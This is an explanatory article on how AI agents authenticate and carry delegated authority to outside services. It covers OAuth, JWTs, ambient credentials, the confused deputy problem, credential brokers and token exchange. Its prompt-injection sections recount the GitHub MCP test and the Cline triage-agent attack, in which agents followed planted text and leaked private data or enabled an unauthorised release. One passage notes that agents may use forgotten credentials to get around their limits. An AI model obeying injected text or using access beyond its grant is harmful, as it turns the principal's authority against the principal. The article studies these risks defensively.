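# How AI agents prove their identity and delegated authority to external services

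## What a service must establish before it acts on an agent's request

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its own steps toward a goal and acts on other systems to carry them out. When a person or an organisation gives an agent a task, many of the steps happen on computers run by others, such as an airline, a bank or a hospital. The operators of those computers did not receive the original instruction, so they have to decide from the contents of the agent's request whether to carry it out. Agent authentication and delegated authorization give them grounds for that decision.

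Suppose Ana tells her travel agent, a software program, to buy one refundable ticket to Lisbon for at most $600 by Friday. The travel agent finds a flight and uses a second agent for the payment. An airline's booking system then receives a request to sell a ticket in Ana's name. Ana is the principal, the person whose authority the agent uses. The booking system is the service, the outside system that decides whether to act on the request.

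Before it acts on the request, the airline must establish who is calling, whom the caller is acting for, and whether that person permitted this action. The caller may be a stranger's program that has learned Ana's name and frequent-flyer number. It may be her real travel agent, which has thousands of customers, but be working for another customer while charging Ana. Or Ana may have sent the agent, but the purchase falls outside what she permitted because the ticket is non-refundable, it costs $640, or it is already Saturday. A check that catches one of these errors won't catch the other two.

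The second question matters partly because someone has to owe the money. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an agent has no legal personhood, so its authority has to trace back to a person or organisation that does. The third question is harder for the airline to answer. It knows the price, date and refund terms of its own ticket and can count the tickets it has sold to Ana, but it cannot see one that her agent bought from a competitor an hour earlier.

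*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reduces all this to one question: may this agent take this action, for this party, at this time? To answer it, the service (or a system it trusts) must authenticate the agent software and, separately, authenticate the human and capture what they meant to delegate. Older software made the second step easier because a server could record a click on a "buy" button as a clear sign of intent. Ana instead typed a sentence, and the agent worked out what her sentence allowed.

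In January 2025 South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, gave the goal a name and a definition. Authenticated delegation means giving an AI system a task that needs tools, the web or a computer environment in such a way that third parties can verify:

- (a) that the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent,
- (b) that it acts on behalf of a specific human user, and
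- (c) that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions.

The definition is unchanged in *Position*, the version that South and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It matches the airline's questions closely but not perfectly. Part (a) establishes that the caller is an agent, but the airline wants to know which agent. *Position* addresses this by letting the authorization carry a unique identifier. Part (b) refers to a human user, but many agents will work for companies.

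South and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. *Authentication* confirms an entity's identity. *Authorization* determines what that entity may do and which resources it may access. *Auditability* means that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. For the airline, authentication covers the first two questions and authorization covers the third. Auditability matters a month later, when Ana disputes the charge and the airline has to show why it sold the ticket.

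Other papers divide these questions slightly differently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) puts "who acts for whom" under identity binding and uses "delegation" for the limits on the authority passed along. *Artificial Id* (2026) is about agents that run for long periods on standing instructions and pick their own next task. It argues that holding a user's credential is weak evidence that the user authorised a particular action, and that security has to establish which agent started the action, what authority the user gave that agent, and which part of that authority covered the attempt. That seems right for Ana's much shorter errand too. If she pastes her card number into the agent's prompt and asks it to stick to the budget, the $600 limit holds only if the model follows her instruction and nobody tricks it. South and colleagues use almost the same example, and they prefer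 that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

### Hashes, signatures and tokens

The mechanisms that answer the three questions combine a handful of parts.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a public function computes from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing "$600" to "$6000" in Ana's instruction produces a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash as the first. A short message can therefore identify an exact text by including its hash.

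A **public-key signature** uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. To sign a message, the owner hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the recipient checks the signature using the claimed signer's public key and the same hash function. The check fails if anybody has changed the message or if a different key made the signature. The standard also notes that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which makes it hard for the signer to deny it later. The signature ties the message to a key, but somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to Ana or to her travel agent.

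An **API key** is a cruder credential, a long random string that a service gives a customer. The customer's program sends the key with each request to the service's API (application programming interface), which is the interface for programs rather than people. The service then looks up which account the key belongs to. The request usually isn't signed, so anyone who has the key can use it.

A **session cookie** does a similar job for browsers. HTTP, the protocol of the web, mostly treats each request as if it were the first. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) explains that a server can keep a session going by storing a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser and getting it back with later requests. (The IESG, the steering group that approves internet standards, has approved this text, draft 22 from December 2025, as a Proposed Standard.) After Ana logs in to the airline's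 site, the cookie keeps her logged in, and an agent that drives her browser can use it too. Shared API keys and open sessions are the usual examples of ambient credentials, which work for any request from the agent's environment, whatever the task.

A **token** is a string that represents an authorization, which a program presents in place of a password. It normally has an expiry time and a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. Some tokens are meaningless strings that the service looks up with the issuer. Others contain the authorization data and a signature, so the service can check them itself.

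The commonest format for the self-contained sort is the **JSON Web Token**, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specify (they suggest pronouncing it "jot"). JSON is a plain-text way of writing names and values. A signed JWT has three parts with full stops between them: a header that identifies the signing algorithm, a set of claims, and the signature over both. The first two parts are merely encoded for safe transport, so anyone who gets hold of the token can read them. Decoded, the claims in a token for Ana's purchase might look like this:

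```
{
  "iss": "airline-authorization-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "airline-booking-service",
  "exp": 1791201600,
  "jti": "b41f0c7e92d6",
  "scope": "tickets:buy"
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer and "sub" is the subject, the party the claims are about. "aud" is the audience, and a service not named there must reject the token. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, noon UTC on Monday 5 October 2026), and "jti" is a unique identifier that helps a service notice when somebody presents the same token twice. Jones and colleagues make all these fields optional and let each application require the ones it needs. The "scope" field comes from OAuth rather than from their list.

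### The OAuth roles and a basic grant

OAuth is the standard way to let one program use an account at another company without handing over the password. The version in force is that of Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, whose own example is a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. It has four roles:

- The *resource owner* can grant access. This is the principal, Ana.
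- The *client* is the application that makes requests with the owner's authorization. This is the travel agent.
- The *resource server* holds what the client wants to reach. This is the service, the airline's booking system.
- The *authorization server* issues tokens after it has authenticated the owner and obtained her approval. The airline may run it alongside the booking system or rely on a separate one.

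The developer first registers the travel agent with the authorization server, which issues a public client identifier and usually a secret. A grant then works as follows.

1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. The link contains the agent's client identifier, the scope it wants, a return address, and a random value called "state".
2. The authorization server logs Ana in and asks whether she wants to let the travel agent buy tickets on her account. The agent never sees her password.
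3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code and the same "state" value, which the agent compares with the one it sent. That comparison guards against a response that an attacker has planted.
4. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, without going through the browser, and authenticates itself with its secret.
5. The server checks the agent, the code and the return address against each other. If they match, it replies with an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which the agent can later trade for a new access token.
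6. The agent sends the access token to the booking system with its request. The booking system validates the token and, if the scope covers the request, sells the ticket.

The client gets a code first and exchanges it for an access token so that the token doesn't pass through Ana's browser, where other software might pick it up. The code does pass through the browser, so its use is limited. Hardt recommends that a code last ten minutes at most, and a client may use it only once. If the authorization server receives the same code again, it must refuse the request and should revoke the tokens it issued for that code if it can.

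*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a nearly finished successor, merges the 2012 text with later security advice. Its latest version, number 17 from October 2026, is still an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft and aims to send it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) in December 2026, according to the previous version's status page. The draft drops two older kinds of grant, including the one in which the user typed her password into the client. It also requires PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), in which the agent sends the hash of a fresh random value in step 1 and the value itself in step 4, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot redeem it.

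The airline can be fairly confident about whom the agent is acting for, since Ana logged in at a server the airline trusts. It can be less confident about who is calling. The authorization server authenticated the agent in step 4, but the booking system receives only the token, and an ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Hardt and colleagues also don't specify how an authorization server should find out who really operates a client.

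The third question has the least complete answer. OAuth leaves each authorization server to define its own scope strings, and a string such as "tickets:buy" does not specify Lisbon, a refundable fare or the $600 limit. A developer could add a claim such as "max_price" to the JWT, but Jones and colleagues tell recipients to ignore claims they do not understand unless the application requires otherwise, so the airline would be bound by the limit only if it had already agreed to enforce it. The payment agent adds another difficulty, because the basic grant has one client and Ana's errand involves two. South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, judges that OAuth 2.1 works well for agents within a single trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when agents work across organisations or without the user.

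### How a delegation comes to exist

In the scheme of South and colleagues, Ana first logs in to an OpenID Provider, a server that confirms users' identities to other sites. She then registers the travel agent there so that services can look it up later, though the company that supplies the agent could register it automatically when she creates it. Finally, she issues a signed token that authorizes the agent to do certain tasks for her. In a plain OAuth grant, the last step is simpler because Ana only clicks "allow" on a consent screen and the authorization server issues the token. Either process creates a record that connects Ana, a particular agent and a set of permissions. Ana can then go offline, so the travel agent has to convince the airline without her.

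## Ambient credentials and why they are risky for agents

Ana could skip the registration and the consent screen by typing her airline password into the chat or letting the travel agent work in a browser where she is already logged in. The agent would probably still buy the ticket. The airline would receive a valid credential but have little way of telling whether Ana, her agent or somebody else was using it.

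*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines *ambient authority* as authority that its user exercises but does not select. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens for the right people. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests to open a file without specifying which of its permissions to use, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

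An API key is also ambient for the language model in a typical agent, even though a program has to present one particular key. The model only chooses an action, such as "list my bookings", and the software around it adds whatever key the developer put there. The software does this for every request, even if a stranger's text prompted it.

### The forms they take

The simplest form is a shared password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes giving agents personal and work credentials as a pattern that has quickly become common. If Ana gives an agent her airline password and later disputes a charge, the airline can tell from its records only that somebody with her password bought a ticket. Fisher and Galluzzo call this an accountability gap, and they consider it especially serious for payments and health records, where the parties may need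 to prove who did what. The problem is hardest for consumer services, which have little or no control over which agent a customer uses and may struggle to distinguish it from the customer.

Ana stays logged in to websites so she doesn't have to retype her passwords. An agent that operates her usual browser can use every session cookie in it, so when she sends it to the airline's site, it may also have access to her email and bank accounts.

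Developers often use API keys and long-lived tokens because they are the fastest way to get a prototype working. NIST objects that an API key doesn't prove who is calling and usually gives access to a service's entire API. People also leave keys unencrypted in configuration files, notes and logs. Any agent or other program that can read those files can read the keys.

Finally, many people run an agent on their own computer under their own account. The operating system treats every command from the agent as a command from the user. This is the same as the Unix case, except that a language model chooses the commands. The account may also give the agent access to saved passwords and keys for everything else the user does.

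Fisher and Galluzzo's diagnosis is an expert judgement based on public comments and conversations with companies in the field, and it doesn't measure how common each habit is. They group the habits as credential sharing, static and long-lived credentials, broad access, and local user accounts. They treat broad access as a problem that can remain after the others are fixed, since a company can replace its API keys with OAuth and still issue tokens that allow far too much. They also don't think asking a human to approve every step is the answer, because people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without reading.

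### The confused deputy

The classic example of harm from ambient authority is an accident with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, calls it "a nearly true story", with the inessential details changed.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics about which language features people used and write them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

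The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and rejects each of them:

- The compiler could refuse to write to files outside the user's own directory. But users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
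- It could refuse any file in SYSX. But nobody had invented the name SYSX when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL. But that wasn't the only sensitive file there, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a license for an unrelated purpose. To foresee this, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules for opening files also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

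Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It ran with the user's permissions, and its license gave it access to SYSX. It should have used the license only for the statistics and the user's permissions only for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare then added a command that let a program switch between the two, so a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. But some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

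Hardy came to favour the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and he cannot direct output to the billing file because he has no capability for it. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and uses it only to write statistics. Hardy had a stake in this, as he worked for a company that had built an operating system on capabilities, but Miller and colleagues reach the same diagnosis in more general terms. They say confusion is likely when one party names the resource and another supplies the permission to use it.

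Ana's travel agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has her credential for one purpose, and other people can influence what it does. But the compiler took a file name from the user in one place, where a programmer could at least have checked for problems, while almost any text an agent reads might affect both which action it takes and what it acts on. For this reason, the security vendor Semgrep expects agents to make confused deputies more common, according to its blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

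### The argument applied to agents

Spelled out, the case against ambient credentials for agents runs as follows:

1. The agent reads text that strangers wrote.
2. It sometimes treats that text as instructions.
3. Its credential works for any request it makes.
4. The service cannot see whose instruction prompted a request.
5. So a stranger can direct the principal's authority.

The argument depends on the second step, which people often leave out. If a model could perfectly distinguish Ana's instructions from the text of a hotel review, a broad credential would be a much smaller problem. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called *prompt injection*.

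Agents can't easily avoid reading text written by strangers. An agent booking travel for Ana has to read fare pages and hotel descriptions as well as her messages. Trustworthy tools don't solve this, because a search tool that works correctly can still return a deceptive page.

A demonstration from May 2025 shows these steps in practice. Developers use the website GitHub to store code in public or private repositories. GitHub's connector lets AI agents work with a user's repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which the company's researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. Anybody can post a bug report on a public repository, so they posted one containing instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked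 an agent running on the model Claude 4 Opus to look through the reports. The agent found the planted text, collected material from the private repositories and published it in the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Invariant Labs stress that the connector's code had no bug. The owner had connected the agent to the whole account, and the agent used that access on a stranger's behalf. Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal information, but can make Ana's agent buy the wrong ticket without getting any data out. Blocking the agent from sending data out would therefore protect her private data but not her money.

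The researchers staged this attack on accounts they had prepared, using a single model that is now more than a year old, and Invariant Labs sold a product to defend against such attacks. The test shows that the attack could work, but not how often it would. As a safeguard, the Claude desktop app asks the user by default to confirm each use of a tool. Invariant Labs writes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as the researchers' suspicion, which seems the right level of confidence.

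In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a filter that looks for secrets, such as passwords and keys, in what agents send to and receive from public repositories. The filter closes one route for leaking credentials, but it would not have stopped the salary leak, because a salary doesn't look like a password. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which keeps strangers' text and private data out of the same session. This works against the salary leak, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

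### An attack in the wild

In February 2026, somebody used prompt injection to attack the AI coding tool Cline. Cline's developers used an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports posted on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), an account by the security researcher who found the flaw, explains that the agent ran with broad privileges. Between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have taken control of it through a bug report. An attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's automated build system reused, and so obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. Those credentials were meant for nightly test builds, but the marketplaces gave them the same access as the credentials for regular releases.

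Khan published his findings on 9 February. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days later to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who updated the tool also got a second AI agent, OpenClaw, which they hadn't asked for. According to the account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), there were roughly 4,000 downloads.

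AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) is more cautious about the attacker's route, as the word "Reportedly" in its title suggests. It records that the attacker used a publishing token that was still valid on 17 February. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token that day. The company described OpenClaw as non-malicious and reported no evidence that the attacker had exposed user data.

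The attack began with prompt injection, and the rest was a fairly ordinary attack on a build system. Both parts depended on credentials that gave too much access. The agent that sorted bug reports had privileges it didn't need for that task, and a token for test builds could publish to every user. The Cline incident also shows that such attacks don't need a principal who carelessly clicks "allow", because the agent ran automatically whenever a report came in.

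### How far the credential reaches

Ambient credentials are dangerous even when nobody misleads the agent, because attackers can steal them. The largest documented case involving an AI agent's credentials is the theft of OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' records about their own customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), by Google's threat intelligence researchers, reports that an attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from these accounts. The theft began by 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

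The attacker then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Larsen and colleagues think this was the attacker's main purpose. The keys that people leave in notes and support tickets, which NIST complained about, let an attacker use one stolen token to get into other systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. On 28 August Google's researchers confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts.

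The attacker presented the stolen Drift tokens directly, and nothing in Google's account suggests that anybody had to mislead the chat agent, so Drift wasn't a confused deputy. Security advisers recommend OAuth tokens like these in place of passwords, but they still worked for whoever presented them. Sender-constrained tokens would have been much less useful to the attacker, because they work only with proof that the presenter has a particular private key.

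Because the tokens were limited, the attacker could reach only the Google accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not other accounts in the same organisation. An administrator's password could have let the attacker do much more damage.

At the other extreme, some servers ask for no credential at all. If a tool server has its owner's database password and accepts requests from anybody, anyone who finds it on the internet can use the access the password grants without ever seeing the password. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, writes that the security company Knostic identified 1,862 MCP servers and manually checked 119 of them, all of which listed their tools to a caller who had presented no credential. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, goes further than the original report, stating that Knostic scanned approximately 2,000 servers and found every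 one without authentication.

That makes the tested sample about 6% of the number in Prakash's claim, and it wasn't a random sample of MCP servers. The team looked for servers that answered an opening message from an unauthenticated caller, so a server that rejected such callers was unlikely to be counted. For ethical reasons, Goldberg and his colleagues never ran a tool, so they didn't test whether the servers would also have carried out an unauthenticated caller's request. The scan shows that open servers were easy to find, but it gives little evidence of what share of all servers were open.

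More servers can be found now. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counts 12,520 that anyone could reach over the internet on 28 April 2026. Of these, 687 advertised tools for controlling a computer system, such as running commands. A reachable server may still require authentication, but Censys notes that the protocol doesn't require it by default.

### Whether a narrower token is still ambient

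Suppose Ana gives her agent a token that only allows ticket purchases on her airline account. The token is still ambient within that scope, because it works for any ticket the agent decides to buy, whether the decision came from Ana's request or from instructions an attacker planted on a hotel page. One objection to giving agents passwords is that a stranger can direct how the agent uses them, and the same objection seems to apply to the token.

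Miller and colleagues concede that making a program choose among separate keys helps it avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the program also has to remember what each key is for. A program that tries every key until one works gains nothing from having separate keys, and agents may well do this. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent pursuing a goal can find forgotten credentials and use them to get around the limits on its own credentials.

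Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, built a small programming language to define exactly when a program is free of confused deputy attacks. They proved that capabilities block many such attacks but not all. In the compiler story, the attacker explicitly names the billing file, and capabilities prevent that because he has no capability for that file to pass along. But an attacker can also designate a target implicitly, by influencing which of its own capabilities the deputy uses. For example, he might supply a number that the deputy uses to pick one of its own files. Capabilities rule out every attack if programs obey certain restrictions, but Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that these would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

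Their theorem is about a small formal language, not language models, but it raises a concern for agents too. A hotel page can mislead Ana's agent without supplying a token or naming a file, because the agent already has a token and the page's text can influence how the agent uses it. Rajani and colleagues' alternative is to track the provenance of data, so that the system can identify values an attacker could have affected and refuse to use them for sensitive operations. That is possible in a programming language with precise rules, but it is much harder to determine which sentence in a long prompt caused a model to choose a particular flight.

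The objection is correct, but scopes are still useful because they limit the harm a confused agent can do, even though they don't prevent the confusion. If the agent has Ana's password, a stranger who misleads it may be able to spend her frequent-flyer points, cancel her other trips and change the email address on her account. If the airline instead limits the agent to buying one refundable ticket to Lisbon for at most $600, the worst the stranger can do is make it buy a bad ticket, perhaps with two stops, and Ana can get a refund.

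### What the service can see

The service cannot tell whose instruction prompted a request, but if somebody has stolen the credential, it has some chance of catching the thief by watching for suspicious network addresses and software names. Larsen and colleagues published a list of those the Drift attacker had used. Several of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

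A service has much less chance of detecting a misled agent, because the request comes from the usual computer and software during a task the principal did ask for. Enterprise Security Tech, summarising security guidance for organisations, similarly warns that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while "appearing legitimate in audit logs". An airline could ask the agent whose instruction it was following, but an agent that had mistaken a stranger's text for part of Ana's task would name Ana.

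The airline might notice an odd purchase by comparing it with Ana's past behaviour, as banks do with card payments, but the result is only a guess. The airline could flag an unusual trip that she wanted and miss an ordinary one that a stranger booked.

### Credential brokers

One response to these risks is a *credential broker*, a program that keeps the principal's secrets and logs in on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use a password without being given it. The password manager 1Password began offering one for cloud-hosted browsers in October 2025, in partnership with the browser company Browserbase (Business Wire, 2025). On 16 July 2026 it launched 1Password for Claude, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as granting access only for a single session, after a biometric check.

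If Ana's travel agent ran on Claude, a login at the airline would go like this, according to the security notes that 1Password publishes:

1. Ana pairs the two apps once. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature to confirm that Anthropic published it, and Ana approves the pairing.
2. Each new agent session gets its own cryptographic keys and has to prove possession of them with every request. One session can't use a login that Ana approved for another.
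3. When the agent reaches the airline's login page, it asks 1Password for access and can give a reason. 1Password treats everything in the request as an unverified claim and uses it only to look for matching logins.
4. A prompt on Ana's screen shows the login, and she approves it, picks another or refuses.
5. The login travels in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension, which fills it in only if the page matches the website saved with that login. The agent stops reading the page in the meantime.
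6. The extension submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the fields before the agent looks again.

The extension keeps approved logins only in memory, for at most nine hours. While the agent controls a browser tab, 1Password removes its buttons and suggestions from the page so the agent can't use them to get a password Ana hasn't approved.

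A model can't repeat a password that never entered its context, however cleverly someone asks. The website check also protects Ana against a fake airline page, which an agent might not recognise as fake. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a "credential wallet" on the same principle, a separate process that keeps an agent's private keys and signed credentials out of the model's reach and returns only the finished proofs that a service requests. The paper doesn't claim that this removes the risk of theft entirely, since much depends on how carefully the wallet is built.

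But once the broker has logged in, the airline's cookie is in the browser and the agent is working inside Ana's session. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. Its guarantees cover storing, approving and filling in the credentials, and the agent's own safeguards have to govern what happens after that. Anthropic's help page *Get started with 1Password for Claude* also warns that AI in the browser "still carries risk". The integration, which is still in beta on macOS, doesn't fill in credit cards, but that won't protect Ana if the airline has already stored her card.

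Ana has therefore approved only the login, not a purchase. If a hotel page misleads her agent a minute later, the agent can buy the $640 non-refundable ticket without learning her password, and the airline will record both the login and the purchase as Ana's.

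## Acting as the user and acting for the user

Acting *as* the user is called impersonation, even when the user has given the agent permission. If Ana's agent makes a purchase this way, the airline's records show the purchase as her own. In delegation, the agent acts *for* the user and keeps its own identity, so the airline sees both who is making the request and whose authority is behind it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, published by the IETF in 2020 as RFC 8693) covers both acting as the user, which it calls impersonation, and acting for the user, which it calls delegation. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context, and a service in that context cannot tell them apart. With delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is acting as B's representative.

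Impersonation can still have limits. A token might let the agent pass for Ana for only ten minutes or one purchase. This limits the damage a confused or dishonest agent can do just as much as a delegation token with the same limits would, but the airline doesn't learn that an agent is involved.

That matters if the agent buys the $640 non-refundable ticket and Ana disputes the charge a month later. The airline's evidence depends on how the agent got in:

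| What the agent presents | Whom the airline sees | What the airline can log |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's password or open session | Ana | Ana bought a ticket |
| An impersonation token | Ana | Ana bought a ticket, using a token with certain limits |
| A delegation token | The travel agent, acting for Ana | The travel agent bought a ticket for Ana |

Although the booking system may not detect an impersonation, Jones and colleagues note that other parts of the identity system may. The authorization server, for example, may have recorded that the travel agent asked for the token, and the airline could later match that record to the sale. This helps with the dispute, but it comes too late to affect the airline's decision to sell.

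If the airline can identify the agent at the time of the request, it can treat the agent differently from Ana. It might ask her to confirm any agent's purchase above $500, or refuse requests from one AI travel agent after a faulty update while still letting her buy her own tickets. With impersonation, it can't block the agent without also blocking Ana. Delegation also protects the agent's maker, who may need to show that Ana made a disputed purchase herself.

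The main advantage of impersonation is that it requires no changes to the service, because any service with user accounts can already handle requests from Ana. It also lets her use an agent that the service's operator would prefer not to admit.

### The "speaks for" calculus

The distinction between acting as the user and acting for the user is older than OAuth. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) presents a logic for deciding who is responsible for a request that has passed through several machines, programs and keys. In this logic, anything that can make a statement is a "principal", so Ana, her agent and her private key are all principals.

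Their central relation is "speaks for", which they write as an arrow:

```
A ⇒ B     if A says s, then B says s
```

In the logic, a key "says" whatever somebody signs with it, so if the airline knows that a certain key speaks for Ana, it can treat a message signed with that key as hers. The airline grants a request if the party making it speaks for somebody on the airline's access list. Ana can also create this relation herself by saying that another party speaks for her, and the airline can believe her because she is the authority on who does.

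Suppose Ana tells an airline that her travel agent speaks for her. The airline then treats everything the agent says as Ana's own statement, whether it is "sell me this ticket" or "change the email address on my account". This is the broadest form of impersonation. When the agent asks for a ticket, the airline attributes the request to Ana alone.

Delegation needs a second relation, "for". Lampson and colleagues build it from quotation, which they write with a vertical bar. "Agent | Ana says s" means that the agent says that Ana says s. Anybody can quote Ana, truthfully or not, so a quotation has no authority by itself. Ana supplies the authority with a signed statement:

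```
Ana says (Agent | Ana  ⇒  Agent for Ana)
```

When this agent quotes Ana, the airline should treat the statement as coming from "Agent for Ana". This is a separate principal, so the airline can give it its own entry on the access list. For example, the airline might allow "Ana" to change her email address but allow "Agent for Ana" only to buy tickets.

Both parties have to take part, because Ana's statement has no effect until the agent uses it, and the agent's quotation has no force without her statement. The agent also has to indicate when it is using her authority. If the travel agent has its own corporate account with the airline, the airline can then tell whose account to charge. The Tymshare compiler had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

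The logic doesn't help if the agent mistakes a sentence planted on a hotel page for Ana's request. The agent will quote the sentence as Ana's, and her signed statement will support the quotation.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth Token Exchange applies a similar idea to tokens. A program sends the authorization server one or two tokens it already has and receives a new one. The *subject token* represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking, here Ana. The *actor token* represents the party that will act, here the travel agent. In the 1992 logic, the airline could check the signed statements itself, but with Token Exchange it relies on the authorization server to check the tokens and issue a new one that records the result.

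Suppose Ana has logged in with an identity provider that the airline trusts, and it has issued a subject token with these claims (the expiry time is left out for brevity):

```
{
  "iss": "anas-identity-provider",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "airline-authorization-server",
  "scope": "tickets:buy",
  "may_act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
}
```

The "may_act" claim identifies a party that is allowed to act for the token's subject. The exchange then runs as follows:

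1. The travel agent sends the authorization server this subject token and an actor token that identifies the agent. It can also specify the scope it wants and the service where it will use the new token.
2. The server authenticates the program making the request. Jones and colleagues let a server skip this step, but they warn that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.
3. The server validates both tokens. For signed JWTs like these, it would check the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time of each.
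4. The server decides whether this agent may act for Ana. It can do so by comparing the subject of the actor token with "may_act". It also applies its own policy on the service and the scope.
5. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token. Otherwise it returns an error, such as "invalid_target" when it won't issue a token for the service the agent specified.

The new token might contain these claims:

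```
{
  "iss": "airline-authorization-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "airline-booking-service",
  "scope": "tickets:buy",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
}
```

Ana is still the subject, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the travel agent as the party acting for her. Without that claim, this would be an impersonation token. The standard includes examples of both delegation and impersonation. In the impersonation example, the client sends only a subject token, so the server has no actor to include in the token it issues.

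The "may_act" claim is a permission that exists before the exchange, while "act" records who received the authority. Jones and colleagues specify that both claims contain only information that identifies a party, and that an expiry time or an audience inside them has no meaning. So "may_act" can't express that the travel agent may act for Ana only until Friday. That limit has to go elsewhere in the token or in the server's own rules.

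The Token Exchange standard lets the client leave out the actor token, the target service and the scope, and it lets each server decide whether to identify an actor at all. A company could therefore use Token Exchange for all its agents and still issue only impersonation tokens. Summaries of the standard tend not to mention that these parts are optional. For example, Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a vendor's blog post, describes the new token as "scoped, audience-bound" and carrying an explicit record of who is acting for whom. A well-configured server would issue such a token, but the standard does not require it.

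An agent can also accidentally request more access than it needs. If it lists several scopes and several services in one request, it is asking for every scope at every service. For example, if Ana's agent needs to buy from the airline but only search at a hotel, it should make two separate requests. A single request for "search" and "buy" at both would also cover buying hotel rooms.

A token exchange normally doesn't invalidate the original tokens or tie the new one to them. In the standard's delegation example, the new token expires 59 minutes later than the two tokens the client exchanged for it.

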